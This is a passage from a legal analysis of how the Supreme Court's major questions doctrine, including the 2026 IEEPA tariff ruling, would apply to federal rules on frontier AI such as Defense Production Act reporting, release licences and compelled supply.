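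Gorod, Frazelle and Rowell (2023) add two historical objections in *Major Questions*. They argue that the earliest Congresses gave the executive major decisions in broad language, so nothing in the original Constitution required special clarity. They also object that the Court now applies its demand for clarity to statutes written by Congresses that could not have known about it. The older cases Gorsuch cites answer the second objection only in part, since he concedes that the Court encouraged broad claims of delegated power in the later twentieth century, most starkly in *Chevron*. Congress wrote the export-control statute, ECRA, in 2018, when *Chevron* was still the law, but the Court had already said in a 2014 greenhouse gas case that it expected Congress to "speak clearly" on matters of vast significance.

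### Barrett: how people delegate

In the student loan case, Barrett gave her own account of the doctrine as a way to find a statute's meaning, never to override it. She argues that words take their meaning from context, which includes common sense and the structure of government as well as the neighbouring text, and that people who hand over a large power usually make that plain. In her view, a reasonable reader of a federal statute also knows that the Constitution assigns lawmaking to Congress, and so expects Congress to make the "big-time policy calls" itself. When an agency claims an enormous power based on a general phrase, its reading is therefore probably not the most natural one.

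Her example is a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the kids have fun. The sitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with an overnight hotel stay. Nothing in the parent's words rules this out, since the children had fun and the parent set no limit on distance or spending. But most people would say the sitter went too far, because a parent who was happy with an overnight trip would have given some sign of it. Even without express permission, the same instruction could cover the trip if the parent had left park tickets on the counter or the sitter had taken the children on such trips before. In a real case, the tickets correspond to other provisions of the statute and the earlier trips to the agency's past practice.

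Some of the Court's decisions fit this account easily. In 1994 it considered a statute that let the Federal Communications Commission "modify" certain requirements for telephone companies. The commission had used that power to exempt every company but AT&T from filing its rates. The Court said that "modify" implied moderate change, and that one could say the French Revolution "modified" the status of the nobility only as understatement or sarcasm. A judge can reach that result from the meaning of "modify", without a theory of Article I.

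Gorsuch thinks the other cases need a rule requiring clear authorization. Nicotine does affect the body, and stopping evictions during a pandemic may well slow a disease, yet the Court rejected both claims of power. He also turns Barrett's babysitter example against her. The trip was fun by any definition, so he argues that it was wrong because the sitter was using borrowed authority. If the children's other parent had taken them on the trip after the same instruction, it might have been fine. He thinks Barrett relies on his rule about agents without admitting it. Barrett replied in the tariff case that she had never claimed common sense alone explained the decisions, and that the context she considers always included Article I. She added that the two of them might differ only about how much clarity a statute needs.

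Gorsuch is right that the example depends on a rule about agents, but this barely weakens Barrett's argument, because the parent and sitter both know the rule and so it affects what the instruction conveys. A harder question for her is whether members of Congress write with the same rule in mind. Capozzi cites a survey by Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman suggesting that most congressional staff do not understand ambiguous statutes to convey important powers, which supports her view. The comparison is weaker for a law about crises that Congress could not foresee, since a parent who expected trouble would want the sitter to have more latitude.

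Capozzi defends both accounts. He adds that the doctrine has support in precedent and restores a balance between President and Congress, and says any one of these arguments would be enough. But the arguments do not all lead to the same rule. A judge who wants to protect Congress will ask for more clarity than one who only wants to understand what Congress meant, and Capozzi acknowledges that the Court has not settled how much clarity the doctrine requires.

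### Kagan: ordinary interpretation is enough

Justice Kagan agrees that context matters. She reads the words of a delegation, then its place in the statute, and applies what she calls a "modicum of common sense" about how Congress delegates, which includes asking whether Congress has ever granted such a power before or would be likely to. But she also thinks Congress often writes broadly on purpose. An extra demand for clarity changes the outcome only when the government would otherwise have won, so in her view its only independent effect is to take away power that Congress did grant. Justice Kavanaugh, who strongly supports the doctrine, agrees about when it changes the outcome.

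Gorod and colleagues likewise argue that judges who apply the doctrine have to estimate economic and political importance, which is outside their expertise, and that a partisan fight today can in effect change the meaning of a decades-old law. They want courts to use the doctrine rarely, and never on importance alone, rather than abandon it. By their count, the Court had relied on some version of it in at most eleven cases, while a study covering 1983 to 2006 found more than 1,000 cases about agencies' interpretations of statutes.

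Gorsuch accuses Kagan of inconsistency. In 2022 she and two colleagues would have let a workplace safety agency require vaccination for 84 million Americans under a statute about "safe and healthful working conditions", but in the tariff case she read the equally broad word "regulate" narrowly. She replied that ordinary interpretation favours officials in some cases and not in others because Congress writes different kinds of delegation. Ronald Levin, a law professor and critic of the doctrine, agrees with her in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*. He calls the accusation odd because judges regularly read one broad statute more generously than another. Levin seems right. Gorsuch is more persuasive when he points out that much of Kagan's "context" also appears in the doctrine, including the fact that no earlier President had claimed the power. In many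 cases ordinary interpretation and the doctrine will give the same answer, as they did in the tariff case.

### "Regulate ... importation"

The emergency statute, IEEPA, lets the President "regulate ... importation" of property in which a foreign country or its national has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a foreign threat. In February 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and imposed tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods. In April he declared another over trade deficits and imposed tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from almost every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and the total on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 percent. No President had used IEEPA for tariffs before 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs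 Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

Small businesses and twelve states sued. The justices heard two cases together, and on February 20, 2026 they ruled against the tariffs by six votes to three. (They ordered the dismissal of *Learning Resources*, the case that gave the ruling its name, because its two small-business plaintiffs had sued in a district court when only the Court of International Trade could hear the claim. They decided the issue in the other case.)

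Six justices agreed on the core of the reasoning, which compared "regulate" in IEEPA with Congress's use of the word in other statutes. Many statutes let officials regulate something, but the government could not name one in which that power included taxing. For instance, the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading, but the government conceded that it may not tax the trades. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional. When Congress delegates power over tariffs, it does so explicitly and sets limits.

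Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought this was enough. She counted nine verbs and eleven objects in the provision, which make 99 possible actions, and found that none of the other 98 raises revenue. Jackson added that the congressional committee reports described a power to control or freeze foreign property.

In a part of his opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined, Roberts also applied the major questions doctrine. He argued that its reasoning has particular force when the President claims Congress's power over taxation. The President therefore needed clear authorization, and a general verb did not supply it.

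Kavanaugh wrote the main dissent, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined. In 1971 President Nixon had put a 10 percent tariff on most imports, and his administration later defended it under IEEPA's predecessor, which contained the same phrase. An appeals court upheld that tariff in 1975, and Congress reused the phrase in IEEPA two years later. Kavanaugh thought that anyone paying attention in 1977 would have known the phrase covered tariffs. He also found it absurd that a President could block every import from China but not impose even a one-dollar tariff on them. Roberts answered that one limited decision by a specialized court had not settled the phrase's meaning, and that a tariff is a tax and so differs in kind from a ban.

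| Justices | Did IEEPA authorize the tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | The President needed clear authorization and did not have it |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Ordinary interpretation gives the answer, so the doctrine is unnecessary |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | The text and history are clear enough, and the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs |

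### What the votes mean for the doctrine

The Congressional Research Service points out that only the parts of an opinion that a majority joins bind other courts. The tariff ruling therefore neither added nor removed any holding about the major questions doctrine, and lower courts must still follow the power plant and student loan decisions.

The three justices who used the doctrine applied it to the President. In earlier cases the Court had applied it to agencies and cabinet secretaries, which left room to argue that an elected President deserves more trust. Gorsuch's account does not support that argument, because the veto that worries him is the President's. The dissenters based their exception on the subject, foreign affairs, rather than on that argument, and they described the doctrine as covering the executive branch generally. This matters for AI because the Defense Production Act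 and IEEPA both give their powers to the President.

Levin concludes that the doctrine may prove less important than it had seemed, and that Barrett's support for it is now "nominal at best". The second claim goes too far, because Barrett joined all of Roberts's opinion, including the demand for clear authorization, and still expects Congress to make the largest decisions itself. Her doubts are about a rule that would make her reject a statute's most natural reading.

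In a dispute about a domestic AI rule, the doctrine would also have more support than the three votes in the tariff case. Kavanaugh called himself a strong proponent of it, and Thomas and Alito joined his opinion. Adding them to Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett gives six justices who accept some version. Kavanaugh's group and Gorsuch all describe it as a thumb on the scale against the government, or something very like it. Roberts wrote in the power plant case that the Court had used it to reject readings that would "under more ordinary circumstances, be upheld". That makes five votes for the strong version without Barrett. The count covers the justices who decided the tariff case, and Levin's July 2026 review of the completed term still described the same three camps. Because five votes is a bare majority, one new justice could make Barrett's milder version decisive.

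### A release licence under a vague clause

Suppose a 1950s statute lets the Commerce Department "regulate the supply of services essential to the national defense", and the department has used this clause only to set delivery schedules for military contractors. Now it requires developers to get a licence before they open a frontier model to the public.

Gorsuch would very likely call this an extraordinary power, because it lets the department decide whether an industry's main product may reach its customers. He would then look for specific words and find only "regulate". He does not insist on a particular phrase, and said "tax on imported goods" would have been clear enough for tariffs. A clause letting the department require approval before anyone supplied a new service might therefore satisfy him, even if it never mentioned AI.

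Barrett would ask what the clause most naturally means. The department has only ever used it for modest measures, so she would probably rule against the department too. She could rule the other way if the statute elsewhere set penalties for supplying a service without permission, or if the department had licensed other services under the same clause for decades.

Kagan might well uphold the licence, because licensing is a standard way to regulate and does not raise revenue as a tariff does. In the tariff case she said that quotas and quarantines fell comfortably within a power to regulate imports. A power to "regulate" could therefore cover licensing even though it did not cover tariffs, unless other parts of the statute pointed the other way.

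Kavanaugh would ask whether the claimed power is new, how officials have read the clause, whether the subject is within the department's usual work, and whether the wording is obscure. The statute's age and modest history would count against the licence. The government's best reply would be to borrow his point about the one-dollar tariff and argue that, if the statute lets the department stop the supply of a service altogether, it would be strange if the department could not allow the supply on conditions.

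Thomas might not need the doctrine. He believes that Congress, however clearly it tries, cannot delegate the power to make rules that people can lose life, liberty or property for breaking, though he exempts foreign trade. He could therefore find a domestic licence backed by fines unconstitutional. On these facts the department would probably lose six to three, even if the ordinary meaning of "regulate" covers what it did.

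## What makes a question major, and whether frontier AI rules qualify

That imaginary licence would probably lose because most of the justices would see the power to grant or refuse it as extraordinary. They have no formula for deciding this, so they weigh several factors. *Economic Significance in the Major Questions Doctrine* (Lam 2024) quotes a list that Kavanaugh made in 2017 as an appeals court judge: the money involved, the overall effect on the economy, the number of people affected, and the attention the issue had received from Congress and the public. He acknowledged that there was no bright line. The Supreme Court has also considered whether officials found a new power in an old law, whether the subject lies outside the agency's expertise, whether the rule intrudes on state law, and whether Congress has considered the same power without granting it.

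The Court has never said how many signs of a major question a case needs or how much weight each one carries. The results of the cases depend more on whether the power suits the statute and the agency than on how much money is at stake. Dollar figures are still the easiest sign to cite, and the sums involved in the AI industry are enormous.

### Money and people

The justices have cited very different kinds of number as evidence of economic size:

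| Case | Figure | What it measured | Did the government win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction ban (2021) | Nearly $50 billion | Rental aid that Congress had provided | No |
| Workplace vaccine rule (2022) | 84 million people | Workers who needed a vaccine or regular tests | No |
| Power plants (2022) | Billions of dollars | Cost of complying with the rule | No |
| Student loans (2023) | $430 billion | Debt the plan would cancel | No |
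| Tariffs (2026) | $4 trillion | Projected cut in the federal deficit | No |
| Tariffs (2026) | $15 trillion | Possible value of trade agreements | No |

*Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* shows how rough the Supreme Court's estimate of a rule's economic effect can be. In 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned evictions in places where COVID-19 was spreading quickly. The ban covered about 80 percent of the country, where between 6 and 17 million tenants were at risk of eviction. The CDC relied on a 1944 law about stopping the spread of disease, which gave examples such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Court used the emergency rental aid Congress had provided as a stand-in for the ban's effect on the economy.

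In the tariff case, the government presented the figures as benefits in its own brief. Roberts wrote in the Supreme Court's lead opinion that the government "boasts" of the tariffs' consequences, and he counted those consequences against the government. An official who announces that a new AI licence will save the country from catastrophe may be supplying the same sort of evidence against the licence.

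The best figure for a reporting rule is the Commerce Department's estimate for its 2024 proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024). The department expected companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, and thought zero to 15 companies then exceeded the reporting thresholds. At a generous $500 an hour, the reports would cost $2.5 million a year, or one twenty-thousandth of the figure in the eviction case.

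The department had an obvious interest in a low cost estimate. It wanted notifications every quarter and answers to its follow-up questions within 30 days. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the main business lobby, replied that the department had not justified the quarterly schedule and should ask for annual reports. But even if the true cost were a hundred times the estimate, it would be only $250 million.

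That would be enough to make the proposal a "major rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which generally uses a threshold of $100 million a year. The department also classed its proposal as a "significant regulatory action", which means the White House reviews it. A rule can get that label just for raising a novel issue. Neither label has any bearing on the major questions doctrine, since agencies issue many major rules that no one thinks are beyond their power.

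A release licence could cost far more. If a developer expected a new model to bring in $2 billion a month and had to wait three months for permission, it could lose $6 billion. Five such developers could lose $30 billion, which is not far below the figure in the eviction case. The real loss would be smaller, because many customers would keep paying for the older model and buy the new one later. But a court that accepted rental aid as a measure of an eviction ban's economic effect would probably accept a rough estimate for a licence.

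The cost of compelled supply is harder to estimate. If the government pays for what it takes, the developer's main costs are altering the model and losing any customers who object. For one contract, these costs might be small compared with any figure in the table.

The number of people regulated also favors the government. The workplace vaccine rule imposed requirements on 84 million people. Even a strict release licence would bind only developers, though millions of their customers might have to wait for a new model.

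### A large industry and a large power

AI is transforming the economy, but that alone does not mean every federal rule about it raises a major question. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) come close to arguing that it does. They write that there is "no doubt" that approval rules for AI will trigger the doctrine, because regulating AI is a profound question of political and economic significance. They cite private investment of more than $100 billion in 2024 alone, and the industry has grown a great deal since then.

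The argument has some support in the cases. In the tobacco decision, O'Connor pointed out that the FDA was claiming authority over an industry that made up a significant portion of the American economy. Gorsuch's test in the power plant case uses similar words. If the measure is the size of the industry, frontier AI easily qualifies.

But many ordinary rules concern enormous industries. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises markets worth trillions of dollars, but that doesn't mean Congress must vote again before it can issue a new disclosure form for brokers. In 2024 the Court suspended an ozone rule because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably not explained it properly. The challengers faced costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions, but the Court did not call the question major. The rule in *Loper Bright* could have cost a fishing boat up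 to $710 a day and about a fifth of its returns, and the Court treated the case as an ordinary dispute about a statute.

*Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) shows the difference between a large subject and a large power more clearly than any other case. The EPA had concluded that once it limited greenhouse gases from cars, the Clean Air Act also required it to demand permits from their stationary sources. So many buildings burn fuel that construction permits would have risen from 800 to 82,000 a year. By Lam's account, operating permits would have reached 6.1 million, and the new permit holders would have included shops, schools and churches. The Court rejected the EPA's reading of the act.

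In the same decision, the Court let the EPA require greenhouse gas controls at plants that already needed permits for other pollutants. Those plants produced about 83 percent of the greenhouse gases from all stationary sources, while the additional ones the EPA had wanted to cover produced only 3 percent. The EPA therefore kept authority over almost all the emissions it had sought to regulate, but not over a huge number of small emitters that it had never supervised. Climate change was equally important in both parts of the opinion, so the importance of the issue does not explain why they came out differently.

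The term "AI regulation" hides differences that a court would care about. A reporting rule gives the government a small power over a large industry. Requiring a licence for every public release gives it a large power, because an official can then decide whether the industry's products reach anyone. Compelled supply is a severe power that the government may use against a single company.

Mark and Scher are therefore probably right about approval rules, by which they mean government control over training, the release of model weights and customers' access. But the $100 billion is a poor reason for that conclusion. They accept that existing laws may let the FDA regulate AI in medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration regulate AI in aircraft. If the technology itself made a question major, the doctrine would threaten those rules too.

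A defender of the shortcut could reply that AI differs from securities or ozone because a general-purpose model ends up in every industry, so any limit on models has effects everywhere. This is a good argument against a release licence but a much weaker one against a reporting rule, which leaves the developer free to sell the model to everyone.

### New powers in old laws

In the 2014 case, Justice Scalia wrote that the Court is skeptical when an agency claims to discover an "unheralded power" in a long-standing statute. The age of the law seems to matter less than whether the power is new. The Court rejected the student loan plan, which relied on a law that was then 20 years old, but in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) it allowed a vaccine rule for health workers under the Social Security Act, which Congress first passed in 1935.

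*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the main precedent for reading an old law to cover a new problem. Environmental groups had asked the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, arguing that it had no authority and that the tobacco decision weighed against finding any. The Court disagreed, five votes to four, because the Clean Air Act defined "air pollutant" to include any physical or chemical substance that enters the air, which covers carbon dioxide. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that the Congresses that wrote the act might not have thought of global warming, but reasoned that they chose broad words because they knew new science would otherwise make the law obsolete.

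Stevens also explained why the tobacco case was different. The FDA would have had to ban cigarettes, while the EPA would only limit emissions, after allowing for cost and the time needed to develop the technology. Congress had passed no laws that conflicted with the EPA's authority. The EPA had not spent decades denying that authority, and in 1998 its general counsel had said the agency had it.

A government lawyer defending AI rules would cite Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), and its reasoning about broad statutory words helps the government's case. But all five justices in the majority have left the Court, and three of the four dissenters, Roberts, Thomas and Alito, remain. In February 2026 the Trump administration's EPA repealed the agency's limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles, partly by invoking the major questions doctrine, so the justices may get a chance to narrow the 2007 ruling.

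*Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) is more recent and had a larger majority. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun makers and dealers to have licences, put serial numbers on firearms and check buyers' backgrounds. It covers any weapon that someone can readily convert to fire. Companies later began selling kits that people could assemble at home into guns without serial numbers. Police sent about 1,600 such guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the government issued a rule that treated some kits as firearms.

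The Court upheld the rule on gun kits by seven votes to two, in an opinion by Gorsuch, the justice most committed to the major questions doctrine. He gave the statute's words their ordinary meaning and found that its definition covered one popular kit, which a beginner had turned into a working pistol in about 21 minutes. Because the challengers had attacked the whole rule at once, the Court left open whether it might be unlawful for kits that need much more work. Gorsuch did not need the major questions doctrine to decide the case, even though gun control is among the most divisive subjects in American politics.

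Both disputes were about applying a familiar power to something new. The EPA had long limited emissions from cars, and the question was whether it could also limit another gas. The gun agency already enforced licences and serial numbers, and it applied them to a new kind of product. In the eviction and power plant cases, the agencies claimed a different kind of power. The CDC claimed the power to regulate rental housing, and the EPA claimed the power to decide how much coal the country should burn. The distinction is imperfect, because the FDA used familiar powers on cigarettes and lost, but Congress had also passed six later laws that conflicted with the FDA's reading.

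The reporting rule mostly applies a familiar power to a new subject, since the Commerce Department has long surveyed industries under the Defense Production Act (DPA). A challenger could fairly object that permanent quarterly reports on planned training runs and dangerous abilities go well beyond a survey, and this is probably the best objection to the rule.

Whether a release licence is new depends on whether it restricts access abroad or at home. The government has required licences to export software before. In the 1990s, as Mark and Scher recount, an encryption program called Snuffle needed one, and its author argued that the requirement kept him from publishing or teaching it freely. A federal district court agreed with him on free speech grounds, which are separate from the major questions doctrine. A licence to export model weights would resemble that practice, but neither the DPA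 nor the emergency and export statutes have an established history of requiring a licence to offer a chatbot to people in Ohio.

The government often uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel supply by moving its own orders to the front of a company's queue. Past practice would give much less support for using the DPA to make a company redesign a model so that it does things the company trained it to refuse.

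### What the agency knows

The Court doubts that Congress gave a large decision to officials who know little about the subject. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the attorney general had declared that doctors who prescribed drugs for assisted suicide, which Oregon allowed, were violating a federal narcotics law. He lost partly because he was a law enforcement official deciding a medical question. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Court would not defer to the Internal Revenue Service on health insurance subsidies because the agency had no expertise in insurance policy. The Court interpreted the law itself and upheld the subsidies, so the government can still win when the justices consider a question deeply significant.

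Two decisions of January 13, 2022 show how much this sign can matter. The workplace safety agency had required companies with at least 100 employees to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested for COVID-19. The Court blocked that rule six to three, reasoning that the agency regulates the dangers of work, while people catch the virus everywhere. But in *Biden v. Missouri*, it let the health secretary require vaccination for about 10 million workers at hospitals and other facilities that accept federal health insurance money.

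The health secretary had never required vaccinations before either. But he had long set conditions to protect patients, including rules on infection control, and stopping staff from infecting patients was an obvious part of that work. The Court allowed his rule by five votes to four, with Roberts and Kavanaugh in the majority. Both rules concerned the same vaccines and the same political fight, but the Court allowed only the one that fit the official's usual work.

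Two offices in Commerce have relevant knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls and industry surveys. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates AI models. The center has no basis in statute yet, but a draft bill described in Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) would give it one. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Mark and Scher point out is not a regulator. The institute can set standards but cannot enforce them.

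That expertise is enough to read safety reports. It is less convincing as a basis for licensing releases, because deciding whether the public should have a model requires weighing its dangers against its uses in medicine, education, business and much else. The Defense Department is well placed to judge what the military needs from a model, so this sign would count little against an order for military use, but it would count more against an order that changed how the model behaved for the public.

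### State law

Courts are more suspicious of a federal rule when it takes over a subject that states normally govern. In the eviction case, the Court noted that the landlord-tenant relationship is the particular domain of state law, and in *Gonzales* the subject was the practice of medicine. States have not traditionally governed AI in the same way, although several now have laws on frontier developers.

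The Commerce Department stated that its 2024 reporting proposal had no implications for federalism. This seems right, because a company can report to both the federal government and a state. Export licences are even less of a federalism concern, since foreign trade is a federal responsibility.

A federal rule would be far more exposed to a major questions challenge if it displaced state laws. In December 2025 President Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The standard would have to rest on communications statutes, chiefly the Communications Act of 1934. It would also be harder to defend because in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have used federal broadband money to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years. An agency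 that overrode the same state laws on its own authority would be adopting a policy close to the one the Senate had just rejected.

The vote is weaker evidence about other AI rules than people sometimes suggest. The senators were deciding whether to restrain the states, not whether the Commerce Department could collect reports or license releases, and many of them probably wanted more regulation of AI at every level.

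The argument returned to Congress in June 2026, when two House members released the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would block state rules on AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the draft as reigniting a fight between the states and the Trump administration. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft could override three state laws aimed at frontier developers.

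### Political controversy

In the power plant case, Roberts thought it suspicious that the EPA's scheme had been the subject of an "earnest and profound debate across the country". He meant the debate about the scheme itself, which was cap and trade for carbon emissions. People also argue fiercely about AI, but a court should ask whether they are arguing about the power the agency claims.

Reporting is the least contested of the three. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require safety reports from developers, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The main disagreement is over the release licence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to the President, called the plan "regulatory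 capture", meaning that large companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves.

A challenger would quote Amodei to show that even a leading developer thinks new legislation is necessary. An executive's opinion in 2026 is not evidence of what a law from 1950 or 1977 means. But it does show that the country is still arguing about whether officials should be able to stop a model, and Roberts used the climate bills to show the same kind of ongoing debate.

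Controversy is the least satisfactory sign of a major question, because it changes while the statute stays the same. A rule that nobody noticed one year could become a major question the next if a presidential candidate attacked it. *VanDerStok* suggests that the justices do not treat controversy alone as enough.

### Whether pending bills show that the power is missing

In the eviction case, the Court noted that Congress had extended the ban once and then let it lapse. It cited a Senate vote against the rule in the workplace vaccine case, and a vote by both houses against the plan in the student loan case. Each is stronger evidence of Congress's position than a bill that no one has voted on.

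On the other side, the majority in *Massachusetts v. EPA* wrote that later Congresses' failure to limit greenhouse gases was no guide to what Congress had meant in the 1970s. In a 1990 pensions case, the Court warned against relying on failed bills, partly because members may vote against a bill if they believe the law already covers the matter. These statements are hard to reconcile with the power plant opinion unless Roberts was measuring the importance of the question and not the meaning of the words. A court that follows him will look at the AI bills, and the FRONTIER Act is the most useful of them.

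Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. The bill would set a single national standard whose requirements depend on the size of the developer, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In August, one sponsor was still pressing for a committee session on the bill in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

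The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, to publish a safety framework, pay for an annual outside audit, and send the Commerce Department regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an assessor licensed by the department. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.

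The bill's strongest power would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack. A final order would need written reasons, and every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it.

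The bill is weak evidence that the department lacks the power to issue the reporting rule. It would create permanent duties, publication requirements, auditors and daily fines, and Congress could want all of these even if the department can already ask for some of the information. Members often write bills to settle a doubt or to require something that an official can already choose to do.

The comparison is much more damaging to a general release licence. The FRONTIER Act, which has bipartisan support, would let the government stop a model only after finding that a catastrophe is imminent. A department that required permission for every advanced model without such a finding would be claiming more power under a vague clause than the bill's sponsors are willing to grant it expressly. The MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before release, but it is also only a proposal, and a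 challenger would argue that Congress is still choosing between the two.

A bill that would amend the disputed statute is better evidence of a gap in that statute than a free-standing bill. One example is the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of advanced chips over the internet. But its supporters might want it only to remove doubt about whether the statute already covers that use.

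Passing the FRONTIER Act would not necessarily help an agency that relied on older laws. The Act would clearly authorize the reports and emergency orders, but a licence under the DPA would then conflict with a newer and more specific scheme, the same problem that led the Supreme Court to reject the FDA's tobacco rule. Unless Congress said that existing powers survived, a developer could argue that Congress had chosen emergency orders over licences. An executive that wants the widest reading of the old statutes may be better off if Congress passes no new law.

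### Which AI rules are likely to qualify

The government's worst defeats involved several signs of a major question at once, though courts do not simply count them. The CDC's eviction ban was expensive, unprecedented, outside the agency's usual work and an intrusion on state law, and Congress had let the earlier version lapse. No AI rule under discussion has a combination this unfavorable to the government, except perhaps one that overrode state laws.

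The reporting rule is probably not major. Its cost is trivial by the standards of these cases, it doesn't restrict what developers release, and the department has done similar work before. The most serious risk for the government is that a court would judge the rule by how much power the government's reading of the statute would give it. If section 705 of the DPA let officials demand any information from any company about any risk, that would be a far larger power than the 2024 proposal used.

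Requiring a licence for all public releases probably raises a major question because of the power being claimed, rather than AI's economic value. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) similarly argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models whose developers publish the weights. Requiring a licence only for foreign users would be a closer case, since it would extend an existing system to a new kind of item.

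Orders that compel a company to supply its model are the hardest to classify. An order to provide an existing model to the military at a fair price affects one company and resembles orders the government places all the time. With an order to retrain the model, the government claims the power to design a private company's product. A court could treat that as major even if only one company received the order, because the same reading of the statute would let the President redesign any product the military wanted.

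A court may also avoid deciding whether a question is major. In August 2024 a federal appeals court suspended the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rule, which barred internet providers from favoring some traffic, and said the rule was "likely a major question". In January 2025 the same court struck the rule down through ordinary statutory interpretation, without relying on the doctrine. A developer that sues over an AI rule could likewise win without the court deciding whether the question was major.

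## Whether the Defense Production Act clearly authorizes AI rules

The text of a statute must cover an AI rule, whether or not a court calls the question major. For the Defense Production Act (DPA), the argument depends on two short sections and a definition, and judges have said almost nothing about any of them. *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (Ward, 2025) cites lawyers who call the case law "near non-existent". Ward, who heads an industrial base office at the Pentagon, explains that no President since Truman has used the act on the scale of a wartime mobilization, and that companies mostly cooperated voluntarily during the pandemic.

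### What the act lets the President do

According to the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, section 101 gives the President two powers. The priority power lets him require that contracts he thinks necessary for the national defense "take priority over performance under any other contract or order". To secure that priority, he can make any person he finds "capable" of the work accept the contract. The allocation power lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in the manner, on the conditions and to the extent he thinks the national defense requires.

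The Pentagon routinely uses the priority power, for software as well as hardware. Presidents have used the allocation power much less. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, gives the main examples: the government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian production during the Korean War, and redirected vaccines, test kits and other medical supplies during the pandemic. Rozenshtein also quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the armed forces' appeals court, who regards the broad wording as the kind executive branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". A judge who agreed would hesitate to conclude that Congress chose that wording deliberately.

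Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony from anyone, as far as this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the act. Willful refusal to comply is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers "industry studies" of how well American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department conducts these studies through surveys that companies must answer. In November 2026 Newsroom America listed a new survey under the act, in which the department and the Pentagon will ask roughly 500 manufacturers what is holding back 3D printing in defense work.

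Both sections serve the "national defense", a term Congress has expanded well beyond the military. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, says the term covered military and atomic energy programs in 1950. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the protection of critical infrastructure, which includes computer systems whose failure would badly damage security, the economy or public health. Presidents have relied on this broad definition to invoke the act for civilian goods. Trump used it to keep meat-processing plants open in 2020, and Biden used it to speed up supplies for baby formula in 2022. Mehra thinks both exceeded the act, but no court stopped them.

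A rule against AI-assisted attacks on banks or power grids would easily fit this definition. But the definition only describes the purpose for which the President may use his powers, so he must still show that the rule prioritizes a contract, allocates something or collects information.

### Reports on training runs and safety tests

President Biden's October 2023 order used computing power to decide who had to report. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), a level that no publicly known model had reached. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report large computing clusters that had fast internal networks and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed,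 such a cluster would reach the main threshold in about twelve days.

The department's proposal of September 2024 would have made this reporting requirement a lasting regulation. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs and also covered runs that a company planned to start within six months. The department would have added the requirement to its existing regulations on industry surveys. Trump's revocation of Biden's order left the proposal unfinished, but section 705 did not change, so a later President could try again.

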